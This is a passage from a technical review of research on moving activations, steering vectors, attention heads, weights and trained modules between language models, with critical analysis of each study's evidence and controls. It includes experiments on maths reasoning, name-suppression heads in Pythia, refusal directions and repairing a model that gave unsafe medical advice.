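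$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\|Z_D\|^2} \le \frac{\|Z_H\|}{\|Z_D\|}$$

with equality only if the rotated keys match perfectly up to scale. It made the rotation significantly worse for 13 of the 20 pairs. So the map with the smallest squared error is not necessarily the best one for moving a working part.

Rotations can also be chained. Going from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of going straight from A to C. This suggests that many models share structure, because errors should have accumulated if each pair matched only in its own accidental way. Much of that structure is fairly compact, since a rotation between just 256 principal components of each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

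Cheng and colleagues also studied "dark memories", their term for facts that the host stores but fails to recall, and recovered 18% of them with a rotated donor activation. They take this to mean that recall can fail because the host builds a poor key, even though the fact is in its weights. This conclusion depends on the donor's activation carrying the subject and not the answer. If the activation came from a layer where the donor had already retrieved an answer such as "Paris", it could supply that answer directly, which is the kind of problem Quirke's same-answer control is designed to detect.

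The main result clearly meets grade 3, because an activation from one model reliably has the intended effect in another when tested on new subjects. But the donor supplies only the lookup key, so the host needs its own lookup mechanism and knowledge of French geography. Each new subject also requires another run of the donor.

### Moving a way of reasoning

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to move a capability, which is broader than a fact or a language. They propose that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model.

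In their main experiment, the capability is chain-of-thought reasoning. They gave the donor the same questions with two prompts, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked only for the answer, and took the difference between its activations at the last token. They either averaged these differences or took their first principal component, whichever worked better in development tests. The map between models uses only the $k$ most prominent directions in each. At every layer, they added the mapped vector to the host's activation at the last token, then rescaled the result to the activation's original length. They gave the host only the prompt that asked for the answer alone.

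The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

| Host | Donor | Host alone | With the donor's direction | Host prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
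| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The hosts also wrote longer answers and got more of them right, so they seemed to be reasoning in steps. The last column explains most of the pattern. Gemma 2 9B reasons well when a prompt asks it to, and the moved direction has a similar effect. Gemma 2 2B barely benefits from either. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their method works like a prompt, in that it can only bring out an ability already dormant in the host.

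A second experiment tested whether the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished one, could be moved between models. The direction was the difference between a post-trained donor and its base version, with both prompted to reason. Moving it from Qwen3 4B to the base version of Qwen3 14B raised accuracy on the AGIEval maths test from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained 14B model scored only 67.8%, but this is an odd baseline because the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6%. The tests required an unusual answer format, which may have lowered the larger model's score. Across four maths tests, the average gain was 6.4 points. The steered models also opened their answers in fewer different ways, so the direction may work mainly by making promising openings more likely.

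For each pair of models and each test, the researchers searched for the best number of example questions, steering strength, averaging method and $k$. The best settings varied widely, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 1,024. When $k$ was too high, side effects appeared, such as a model reasoning in Chinese about an English question. These results reach grade 3 in that the host's behaviour changed as intended, but this does not establish that the donor's direction caused the change.

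### Could the map have built the direction itself?

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) had already used a learned map to move steering directions between transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) cites that work but points out a problem with using such a result as evidence of a shared representation. A flexible map can construct the host's own direction for a concept with little contribution from the donor's direction.

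To see how, suppose someone fits a linear map on text that is half English and half French. The host's activations will vary a lot along its own French direction. Least squares will try to reproduce that variation from every donor coordinate that helps to predict it. The fitted map might be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the host's French direction is $(1, 0)$. This map sends the donor's French direction $(1, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$, which looks like a successful lift. But it also sends the perpendicular direction $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 0.5)$, which is only about 7 degrees away. Almost anything from the donor would make this host write French.

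Sending a random donor direction through the same map would expose the problem, because it would steer the host nearly as well as the French direction. The random direction should be used in the host unchanged after mapping. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the part along the host's own direction for the concept, which makes the control less useful here because that part is the leakage being tested for.

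Restricting the map to a rotation is another safeguard, because a rotation preserves angles and so can't map many different donor directions onto one host direction. Bosco and Srinivasan used rotations and report that refusal directions appear to be shared across transformers and several other architectures. They also moved a probe for harmful requests, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in the new model (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance). When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs of prompts, the score fell to 0.33.

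Still, using a rotation isn't a complete safeguard, because in two or more dimensions some rotation can turn any given direction into any other. If the fitting prompts differ mainly in whether they are harmful, the best rotation will line up the two models' harm directions, even if nothing else about the models matches. The mismatched pairs don't rule this out, because mismatching also destroys the harm signal. Fitting the map on text unrelated to the concept is better protection, and a rotation that works for many held-out concepts is stronger evidence than one that works for a single concept. *Plato's Key* meets the second standard, since a single rotation had to work for hundreds of new subjects.

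The Master Key results contain an extreme case of the problem. If $k = 1$, the map uses one direction from each model, $v_D$ and $v_H$, and a single fitted number $w$. It turns a donor direction $d$ into

$$w\,(v_D \cdot d)\,v_H$$

which is always a multiple of $v_H$, the most prominent direction in the host's own activations. Because the method then rescales the vector to a fixed length, all that remains of the donor's direction is a plus or minus sign at each layer. Yet $k = 1$ was the best setting in three of the 24 combinations of models and tests for which Balasubramanian and colleagues list their choices. In one of them, moving the reasoning direction from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 21.0% to 74.3%.

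That gain can't be evidence that a reasoning direction moved between models, because the donor contributed almost nothing. It shows that pushing the host along its own main direction, at a well-chosen strength, was enough to make it reason in steps. The donor can have more influence at larger values of $k$, and a comparison with random donor directions, tuned just as carefully, would show how much it has.

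### A rotation tested on thousands of words

The most thorough test of a rotation comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They computed a steering vector for each of thousands of words. At a given layer, a word's vector is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They obtain it by starting from the word's row in the output matrix, $u_t$, and tracing its influence backward through the later layers:

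$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

The matrix $J$ records how a small change at this layer alters the final layer, averaged over many texts. The researchers paired the two models' vectors for the same word, rather than their activations on the same text. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. The tests covered 56 pairings of 17 language models, and the two models in each pairing came from different families.

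A moved vector for "dog" should make the host output "dog" and also have the right side effects, such as making "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured the effect of each moved vector on 2,499 other words and compared it with the effect of the host's own vector. With a rotation as the map, the rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map scored 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation reached 92% of its score. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs scored zero or below.

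A single rotation had to work for 300 new words, so it can't have been built around any one of them. This is good grade 3 evidence, with two qualifications. The 92% is relative to the best linear map, not to the host's own vector, which would score 1. A linear map between the models' output matrices, which ignores everything inside the models, already scored 0.68, so some of the agreement, particularly in late layers, comes from the models arranging words similarly at the output.

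The rotation even works between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL 2B. When they added it to one half of a picture of two dogs, Qwen3-VL's output described an elephant in that half only. This kind of swap worked in 92% of similar tests. The rotation worked less well for image classifiers trained without text. Moved vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and about two-thirds of that effect applied equally to related classes.

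Normalisation partly explains why a rotation can be enough. *SliceGPT* showed that a model that normalises its stream can rotate it freely but can't stretch it, so the angles between its directions are fixed and worth comparing. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in an image model with a different operation, the rotation did just as well relative to the linear map. They conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations between concepts, which would force their directions into similar shapes. Most of the linear map's remaining advantage came from stretching individual axes. A rotation that also corrected for how widely each model's activations spread scored 0.84 and 0.77, almost as much as the linear map.

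### Reading moves more easily than steering, and fit is not function

Sadeghi and Becker compared grades 2 and 3 directly. They fitted affine maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on unlabeled neutral text, then used the maps to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. To compare the steering vectors fairly, they scaled each one until it changed the host's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

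Moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the host's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases. This difference is not firmly established, because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Part of the difference may also come from how probes and steering vectors are scored. A probe only has to rank texts correctly, which it can still do if its direction is slightly wrong, whereas a steering vector loses effect as its direction gets further from the best one.

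Reading tools don't always transfer better than steering directions, however. *VERS* (2026) mapped a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size up to 235 billion parameters. But a tool that turns the small model's activations into written explanations worked only partly on activations mapped from larger models. The tool describes a whole activation, so it needs the map to be accurate in nearly every direction, not just the one used for steering.

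A good geometric fit also doesn't guarantee that a moved activation will be useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that a rotation between an English model and a separately trained French model matched corresponding activations correctly 98.1% of the time at the best layer, and that more flexible maps did no better. This is strong evidence at grade 1. But in *LatentPort* (2026), Piepereit injected mapped activations across architectures and found that alignment scores did not consistently predict whether the host's behaviour would change.

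*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a clear failure of this kind. A linear map carried activations from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M, with the aim of helping the larger model answer questions that require combining several facts. The map fitted well, but the activations didn't help. The experiment covered one pair of models at one fixed depth, and the task required more than a single key or direction. The paper suggests training the map to make the activations useful to the receiver, not just similar to the receiver's own. That might well work better, but the map would then be learning the task, so a success would be weaker evidence that the donor's activations had carried the skill.

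## Copying heads, layers and weights from one model into another

Unlike a fitted map, a weight transplant moves the component's own computation, so it is the only kind of experiment that can reach grade 4. Researchers have mostly tried it between closely related models, such as two checkpoints of one training run or two models fine-tuned from the same base. How much we can learn from these experiments about lifting in general depends on whether they would still work between unrelated models.

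### One attention head, moved back in time

Two snapshots of a single training run are about as closely related as two different networks can be. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia models on the same kind of sentence as Cao and colleagues, in which "John" occurs twice and the correct next word is "Mary". The models get worse at this task before they get better. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia 160M ranks the correct name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts. By then it has attention heads that promote "John" by copying names. The head that will later suppress the repeated name hardly works yet, giving the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training.

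To find the suppressing head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the finished model with an average and picked the head whose replacement did the most damage. They then moved it from the finished model (the donor) into the early one (the host) in two ways.

For the activation patch, they ran the finished model on a prompt, saved the head's output, and inserted it into the early model during a run on the same prompt. For the weight transplant, they copied the head's query, key, value and output matrices and its own biases into the same position in the early model. The transplanted head then had to find the repeated name using the early model's own activations.

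The table shows the results of the transplant. The score is the model's logit (raw output) for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated one, so a negative score means the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Model | Early model | With the transplanted head | Finished model | Gap recovery | Gap recovery with eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
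| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The share of prompts on which the model preferred the correct name rose to 69%, 89% and 81%. The last column shows that copying arbitrary mature weights into the early model doesn't have this effect, even with eight heads instead of one. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model moved the score only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the head wasn't already producing the right output too weakly.

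The patch helped less than the transplant. It raised the score by 0.583 in the 160M model and 0.752 in the 410M model, or about 13% and 20% of the gap. Patching another head whose output was similar in size changed the scores by +0.013 and −0.351, so the effect is specific to the suppressing head.

The donor's actual output worked less well than the output the host computed itself, possibly because the patched output represents "John" in the finished model's coordinates, whereas the transplanted head builds its output from the early model's own representation of "John". Dahiya and Blondin don't test this explanation, and they treat the patch and the transplant as answers to different questions. Still, the result is a reason not to use a patch to estimate how well a transplant would work.

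This is a grade 4 lift, and it needed no map, even though McCann's data suggest that coordinates drift a good deal within a single Pythia run. But the score compares only two names. On 98.7% of prompts, the top prediction of the 160M model's early checkpoint is neither name, so ranking "Mary" above "John" does not mean the model would write "Mary".

The head also needed information from other components, and the transplant could work only because the early model already supplied enough of it. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP layer's output in the finished 160M model with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the suppressing head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%. Almost none of this influence ran directly from the MLP layer to the head, so it must have passed through components in between.

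Much of the remaining gap seems to come from other heads. When Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted eight heads that promote the correct name in the 410M model, recovery rose from 67.9% to 88.1%, as one would expect if the skill is spread over several heads.

### Seventeen heads that supplied outputs, not weights

In an exploratory experiment from 2026, one researcher tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5 7B that gave bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units (attention heads and slices of MLP layers) and searched for a small set that would restore good advice if their outputs were replaced with those from the model before that fine-tuning. The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

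A language model then judged the answers to 36 new medical questions. The original model gave 30 safe answers, the fine-tuned model gave 3, and the fine-tuned model with the 17 heads patched gave 27. Removing one direction from the activations produced 10 safe answers. Using a feature from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, produced 1. Putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt produced 23, but 9 of the other answers were unsafe, compared with 1 for the patch.

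This experiment copied the outputs of 17 heads from one model into another, not the heads themselves. Both models ran on every prompt, and the donor's values overwrote the host's. The method is the same as for function vectors, except that the activations come from another model instead of another prompt. The donor was processing the same medical question and would have answered it safely, so the patch may have carried much of a finished answer. That makes it a grade 3 result, and the host needs the donor running beside it whenever it is used.

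Copying the weights of the 17 heads might have had no effect. According to the researcher, fine-tuning slightly changed the MLP weights and no others. If so, each attention head has the same weights in both models, and its output differs only because its input does. The researcher's description may be incomplete, though, because the search began with the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most and ended with only heads.

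The researcher also reports that the good model can't be made bad in the same way, but tested this differently, by adding the average difference between the two models' activations to the good model as a single direction. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, compared with a fall to 12 for a random direction of the same size. Two answers became unsafe with the real direction and one with the random direction. The researcher did not patch the bad model's 17 heads into the good model, so the experiment shows only that adding this one direction was not enough to install the bad advice.

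The repair also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, where patching 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama model. The samples are small and the experiment used only one training seed, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

### Copying weight matrices between versions of a model

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied weights between versions of a model. One pair was Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and its update, Phi-3.5 mini. The other was Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version. Both models in a pair answered the same maths questions while the researchers recorded the average size of each weight matrix's output. They then copied the $K$ matrices whose average output size differed most from the better model into the worse one, without further training. This way of choosing matrices can miss important ones, because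 two outputs can be equally large but point in unrelated directions.

The test used 50 questions, five limits on answer length, and five values of $K$ from 8 to 128. The table shows the best $K$ for each limit.

| Pair | Answer limit (tokens) | Host before | Donor | Host after | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 300% |
| Phi | 64 | 16% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Phi | 128 | 16% | 30% | 26% | 71% |
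| Phi | 256 | 34% | 34% | 36% | undefined |
| Phi | 512 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Gemma | 32 | 6% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemma | 64 | 8% | 8% | 8% | undefined |
| Gemma | 128 | 6% | 22% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma | 256 | 6% | 36% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemma | 512 | 6% | 30% | 14% | 33% |

A recovery of 300% means that the host's gain was three times the initial gap between host and donor, not three times the donor's ability. The host answered 3 of the 50 questions before the transplant and 6 after it, and the donor answered 4, so the gap was one question and the gain was three. Recovery would have been 150% if the donor had answered one more question, and undefined if it had answered one fewer.

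Yoon and colleagues suggest that the donor's matrices and the host's remaining ones may work better together than either model does alone. In principle, a host could be good at maths but give long-winded answers, and the donor's matrices could make those answers shorter. The hybrid would then outperform both models, and a recovery above 100% would mean that the two models had different strengths.

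Chance is a simpler explanation. A score of 10% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, twice the size of the gap, and the researchers chose the best of five values of $K$ on the same questions they used for the reported results. The 32-token limit is also strange for a prompt that asks for step-by-step solutions, since few would fit. To show that a hybrid beats both parents, one would choose $K$ on one set of questions and test the hybrid on another, with a pair of models that start far apart.

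The Gemma results at longer limits are more informative because the gaps are wide. The transplant recovered 20% to 33% of the gap, or two to four more correct answers out of 50. Each of these results used 64 matrices, about a third of those in the model's layers, so the transplanted part was not small. Copying 64 matrices chosen at random would show how much the selection matters.

### Moving individual channels

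Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, worked with smaller pieces called channels. A channel is one number in a weight matrix's output, together with the row of weights that computes it. The donor was the general Qwen2.5 7B, and the host was Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which is specialised in maths. Both are instruction-tuned and come from the same pretrained base. They wanted to restore the science performance that the maths model had lost in nine languages while keeping its maths performance in English and Chinese.

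They ran both models on the same questions, averaged how much each channel's output differed between the two, and selected the top 1% of channels for each combination of language and subject. For each selected row $i$, they changed the host's weights to

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i^{host} + \lambda\,(\theta_i^{donor} - \theta_i^{host})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ copies the donor's row exactly, and smaller values blend the two rows. The change affected 4.73% of the model's parameters.

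| Version of the maths model | Science, nine languages | Maths, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.3% | 88.2% |
| With the donor's channels | 16.0% | 87.4% |
| With fine-tuning only | 16.7% | 81.2% |
| With both | 19.2% | 85.0% |
| Donor, for comparison | 25.5% | 78.0% |

The transfer alone recovered about 28% of the science gap. Three established methods for merging whole models recovered at most 8% without hurting maths. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples for each language and subject improved science slightly more than the transfer did, but hurt maths more. Combining the transfer with fine-tuning worked best, so the donor's channels contributed something that fine-tuning did not.

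The transferred channels probably did not carry scientific knowledge. The questions come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing should score about 25%. The donor's 25.5% is no better than guessing, and the host's 12.3% is much worse. A model can score that far below chance if it often fails to give a valid answer, for example by using the wrong format or never reaching a conclusion. The channels may therefore have restored the host's tendency to answer multiple-choice questions in Thai or Arabic, while adding little or no knowledge of physics. Counting the invalid answers before and after the transfer would show whether this happened.

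The overlap between the selected channels also suggests that language mattered more than subject. English maths and English science shared 68% of their channels, and Arabic maths and Arabic science shared 81%, but English maths and Arabic maths shared 25%. (Two random selections would share 1%.) This may be why the method could change the model's answers in nine languages and leave English and Chinese maths nearly intact. Jin and colleagues, however, describe the channels for different abilities as largely separate.

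Only about 4% to 6% of the selected channels were among the 1% whose weights differed most between the two models. A channel can behave differently because its input has changed, even if its own weights have not. The 17 heads could matter for the same reason in a model where fine-tuning had changed other weights. This is a problem for transplants, because a component that behaves very differently in two models may be passing on a difference that arose earlier in the network, and copying its weights would then transfer very little.

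In another experiment, Jin and colleagues combined three models fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B for maths, science and code. Their method averaged 41.8% across the three subjects, and simpler merging methods did almost as well, at 41.0% to 41.6%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to how little ordinary fine-tuning had changed the models. The simpler methods largely failed with the Qwen maths model, which had gone through much more additional training. So even when models share a base, how well simpler merging works seems to depend on how much further training has changed them.

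All four merging methods also scored higher on maths than the best of the three original models (66.4% to 68.4%, compared with 63.6%). Combinations can outperform their parts, as Yoon and colleagues propose, though again by only a few points.

### Grafting whole layers

Han tested whether the similarity of two models' activations at the point of insertion predicts the success of a graft. A graft replaces some of the host's layers with the donor's. The host was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Han made the donors by disturbing some layers in copies of the host by varying amounts, and each graft put the disturbed layers into a fresh copy of the host. Han counted a graft as successful if the host's perplexity less than doubled.

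Of 135 grafts, 64% succeeded. Similarity predicted the outcome fairly well. In a random pair of one successful and one failed graft, the successful one had the higher CKA score 79% of the time. The error left after fitting a Procrustes rotation predicted success equally well and tracked the size of the damage more closely. But grafts of layers 20 and 21 out of 24 failed even with a CKA score near 1.00, probably because small errors so close to the output have a large effect on the predictions.

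These results support Han's prediction in a rather easy setting. Disturbing a layer more makes its activations less similar to the original's and makes it work less well, so one would expect similarity and performance to fall together. The donors also had no skill that the host lacked, so success meant only that the graft did not ruin the host.

Every donor also started in the host's coordinates. Because CKA ignores rotation, two separately trained networks could score near 1.00, and a graft between them that didn't correct for rotation would still fail. Han leaves testing separately trained donors to future work.

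*Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) claims that trained layers can be saved as files and used to carry expertise between models. The method takes three neighbouring layers from the middle of a model and trains them on a subject, between a frozen copy of the model's embedding layer and its output layer. It then inserts them into another copy of the model or a compatible related model. With GPT-2, the trained layers reached a perplexity of 17.3 on encyclopedia text, compared with 668 for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small update to the weights.

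However, the method trains the three transplanted layers and the layer on either side of them for another three to five epochs after insertion. In GPT-2, these five layers contain 28.5% of the parameters. The tests of different insertion points measure perplexity only after this recovery training, so they don't measure how well the layers worked before it. Yosinski and colleagues found that further training can completely hide a bad fit between copied layers and the layers around them. A fair control would apply the same training to the layers at the same five positions in a host model that never received a transplant.

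Some of the scores are hard to believe. In a later comparison on GPT-2 with the same number of training examples, LoRA reached a perplexity of 38.5 rather than the earlier 668, and the transplant reached 28.0. This reduced the transplant's advantage from nearly 39 times to less than 1.4 times. Unmodified GPT-2 is reported to score 698, although it normally scores between about 30 and 40 on this kind of text. One transplant into TinyLlama reached 1.00, which would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. That suggests that the evaluation had an error or that the model had already seen the test text.

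Al-Zuraiqi uses "lossless transfer" to mean only that the saved layers give the same perplexity after someone loads them from the file. The more useful finding may be that transplants interfere with each other. In GPT-2, perplexity was 4.2 with one set of transplanted layers, 6.8 with two, and 18.9 with three, even with recovery training. Donor and host always came from the same model family.

### Models of different sizes

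Only one of these studies takes on the harder case of models that differ in size. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to move knowledge between such language models through their parameters. In one approach, they extracted weights from the donor, used them to initialize a LoRA update in the host, and then fine-tuned the host. In the other, they located the relevant weights and aligned them with the host over a few training steps before inserting them, with no fine-tuning afterwards. Neither approach gave consistently stable results on four benchmarks.

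Tan and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes differ too much in behaviour and in the structure of their parameters, and they call the gap "unbridgeable" in their subtitle. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the failure of two methods doesn't rule out a third. But the method with fine-tuning was also unstable, even though training can usually rescue a poor transplant.

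The previous section's experiments make this failure more puzzling, because activations and steering vectors do move between models of different sizes. Translating weights is harder, since an attention head, like an SAE feature, needs both the probe law and the steering law. With $x_D \approx Bx_H + c$ for reading the host's stream and $d \mapsto Ad$ for writing to it, a head from the donor would need the matrices

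$$W_Q' = W_Q B, \quad W_K' = W_K B, \quad W_V' = W_V B, \quad W_O' = A W_O$$

and the offset $c$ would become three biases, $W_Q c$, $W_K c$ and $W_V c$. If the two streams differ only by a rotation $Q$, then $B = Q^\top$ and $A = Q$, and the formulas reduce to those for a rotated copy of the donor.

If the maps were exact, the translated head would attend to the same words as in the donor and write the matching output. Real maps are far from exact, as Chen and colleagues' moved SAEs showed. Errors might affect an attention head more than an SAE, because the head compares two translated vectors, and a small error can shift its attention to a different word. None of the transplants described here used such maps, so it is unknown how well the translation would work.

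### Is shared ancestry doing the work?

Every clear success with copied weights involved models with a common ancestor. Dahiya and Blondin's donor and host were the same network at different stages of training. Yoon and colleagues describe Phi-3.5 as Phi-3 with additional training, and the two Gemma models share a base, as do the two Qwen models. When the models differed in size, and so could not have inherited matching weights from a common ancestor, the results became unstable even with training.

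Lifting avoids most of its usual obstacles when the donor and host descend from the same model, because both begin with the same coordinates, activation scales and surrounding components. Head 9 in layer 8 of the donor also corresponds to head 9 in layer 8 of the host, so the researcher knows where to put the copied head.

A head's position can differ between separate training runs. Dahiya and Blondin also examined two independently trained GPT-2 models of the same design. Both developed a head that suppresses the repeated name late, after the tendency to promote that name. This was head 10 of layer 10 in one model and head 7 of layer 10 in the other. Copying head 10 into the same position in the second model would overwrite a head with a different function and leave that model's own suppressing head in place. The same function still appeared in both runs, which supports grade 1.

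The best evidence that unrelated networks can be joined comes from Bansal and colleagues, who stitched together image classifiers. But they trained the stitching layer on the task, and they joined halves of networks, which are much larger units than heads or features. In the language-model experiments covered here, every weight transplant that worked relied on shared ancestry or training after the copy.

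This doesn't prove that ancestry is necessary, because hardly anyone has tested it. Suitable models for a test already exist. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine further training runs of Pythia 160M and found the early preference for the wrong name in all of them. Three of the runs changed only the order of the training data, and three changed only the initial weights. One could transplant the mature suppressing head from one run into the early checkpoint of another, both directly and after a Procrustes rotation. All the models have the same width, and the 35.3% recovery within a single run gives a ceiling for comparison.

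If direct transplants worked between runs with the same initial weights but failed between runs with different ones, that would indicate that a shared start is enough to keep the coordinates compatible. If rotating the head then fixed the failed transplants, the shared start would matter mainly because it gives both runs the same coordinates, and a fitted map could replace it. If the rotated head still failed, the more likely cause would be that the other run had arranged the surrounding components differently, as McCann's poorly matching toy networks suggest.

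## Added modules and whether sparse features carry the skill

A transplanted head has to work with the host's existing coordinates and neighbouring components. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new module for the host and using the donor only as something to imitate. The host's weights stay frozen, so any new skill must come from the module. If the module is sparse, they can also check whether a few of its features carry the skill.

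### Fitting a module to a difference

The researcher runs the donor and the host on the same text and records both residual streams at some layer. A small network $f$ then learns to predict the difference between them from the host's activation alone, because the donor won't be running later. Finally, the researcher adds the prediction to the host's stream with a gain $\alpha$:

$$f(x_H) \approx x_D - x_H, \qquad x_H' = x_H + \alpha f(x_H)$$

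A sparse version of $f$ is built like an SAE, but it outputs the difference between two models instead of rebuilding its own input.

If $f$ gave the same output for every text, it would be a steering vector. A module can do more because it computes what to add from each new text. Grade 4 also requires a component to compute from the host's activations, but that component's weights come from the donor, while an added module's weights are newly trained for one particular host. Success in that host shows that a small module can supply the skill there. Adding the module would count as a lift only if it also worked, once trained, in a second host that had no part in the training.

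The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates. In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, subtracting the host's $(0, 3)$ from the donor's $(3, 0)$ gives $(3, -3)$, even though the host is missing nothing that the donor has. A module fitted to such differences would mostly learn the rotation. The studies below that fit a module to activations therefore pair a model with its own fine-tuned version.

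### A module that worked and five features that didn't

In the self-published study *Surgical Post-Training Diffing*, Uyar applied this recipe to Gemma 3 4B, with the instruction-tuned version as the donor and the pretrained version as the host. Uyar fitted a sparse module at one middle layer and one late layer, using only the answer tokens.

The capability score averages three results, each from 100 test prompts: exact answers to general questions, exact answers to maths problems, and correct formatting. The host scored 0, the donor 0.377, and the host with the module 0.070, so the module recovered 18.6% of the gap between host and donor. The donor got none of the general questions exactly right, so the scores come entirely from the 200 maths and formatting prompts. The donor succeeded on about 113 of these and the host with the module on about 21.

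The module seems to have recovered mostly a way of answering. When asked to compute 45 − 4 and give only the final number, the host could already do the arithmetic, but it wrote "45 - 4 = 41" and then began repeating the prompt instead of stopping. With the module, it wrote "41". The average reply fell from 47 tokens to 17, close to the donor's 12.

Uyar then used separate data to choose the five features that seemed most useful for capability, and switched off the rest of the module. The score went back to 0 and the replies to 47 tokens. Five random features also scored 0, as did the average difference between the models. An exact-match score can miss partial progress, but the five features also barely brought the host's predictions closer to the donor's. The divergence between the two was 1.256 without any module, 1.255 with the five features, and 0.901 with the full module.

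So five features were far too few, though the skill might fit into fifty or five hundred. Measuring recovery as the number of features grows would show how many features the module spreads the skill across. All five also came from the late layer, where the module predicted the donor's activations with a larger squared error than a constant guess of the average difference. Yet a module at that layer alone scored 0.067, nearly as much as both layers together, while adding the average difference did nothing. Squared error was a poor predictor of what would work in the host, as it was for Cheng and colleagues' maps.

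Removing features did not have the expected effect either. When Uyar subtracted a group of features associated with wordiness, the replies became slightly longer, and the capability score stayed the same.

### Does a weight edit fit inside SAE features?

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) started from a difference in weights instead of activations. The paper's subtitle, "Stethoscopes, Not Scalpels", means that SAEs help to find where to change a model but not to make the change.

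Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They added this difference, $\Delta W$, back to the original model in 14 of its 34 layers. They chose the layers by looking for SAE features much more active on number theory than on other subjects. They then compared the full edit with a version projected onto the directions of such features.

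| Version of the model | Number theory accuracy | Maths subjects significantly improved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | – |
| Full edit in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| Projected edit in the chosen layers | 33.9% | 0 |
| Full edit in the chosen layers | 39.4% | 5 |

Projection kept about 2.1% of the edit's length with a dictionary of 16,384 features and 3.5% with one of 262,144. These results agree with the abstract's figure that projection discards about 97% of the edit's "energy". But energy usually means squared length, and by that measure the projection lost more than 99.8%.

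Lei and colleagues explain the loss by a mismatch between activations and weights. That may be part of it, but the number of selected features must also matter. The model's stream has 2,560 dimensions, so 16,384 feature directions should span all of it, and an ordinary projection onto the whole dictionary would lose nothing. Three random directions would keep only about $\sqrt{3/2560} \approx 3.4\%$ of an edit's length. The paper labels its projections "rank-3", which suggests a similarly small selection. Projecting the edit onto the same number of random directions would show whether the number theory features capture more of it than chance.

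The projection formula is also narrow because $d^\top \Delta W\, d$ measures only how strongly the edit reads a feature $d$ and writes the same feature back. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to read "remainder" and write "divide". If those directions were at right angles, the formula would score this change as zero, even with both features in the dictionary. A skill can consist of new connections between existing features, and a list of features doesn't include those connections.

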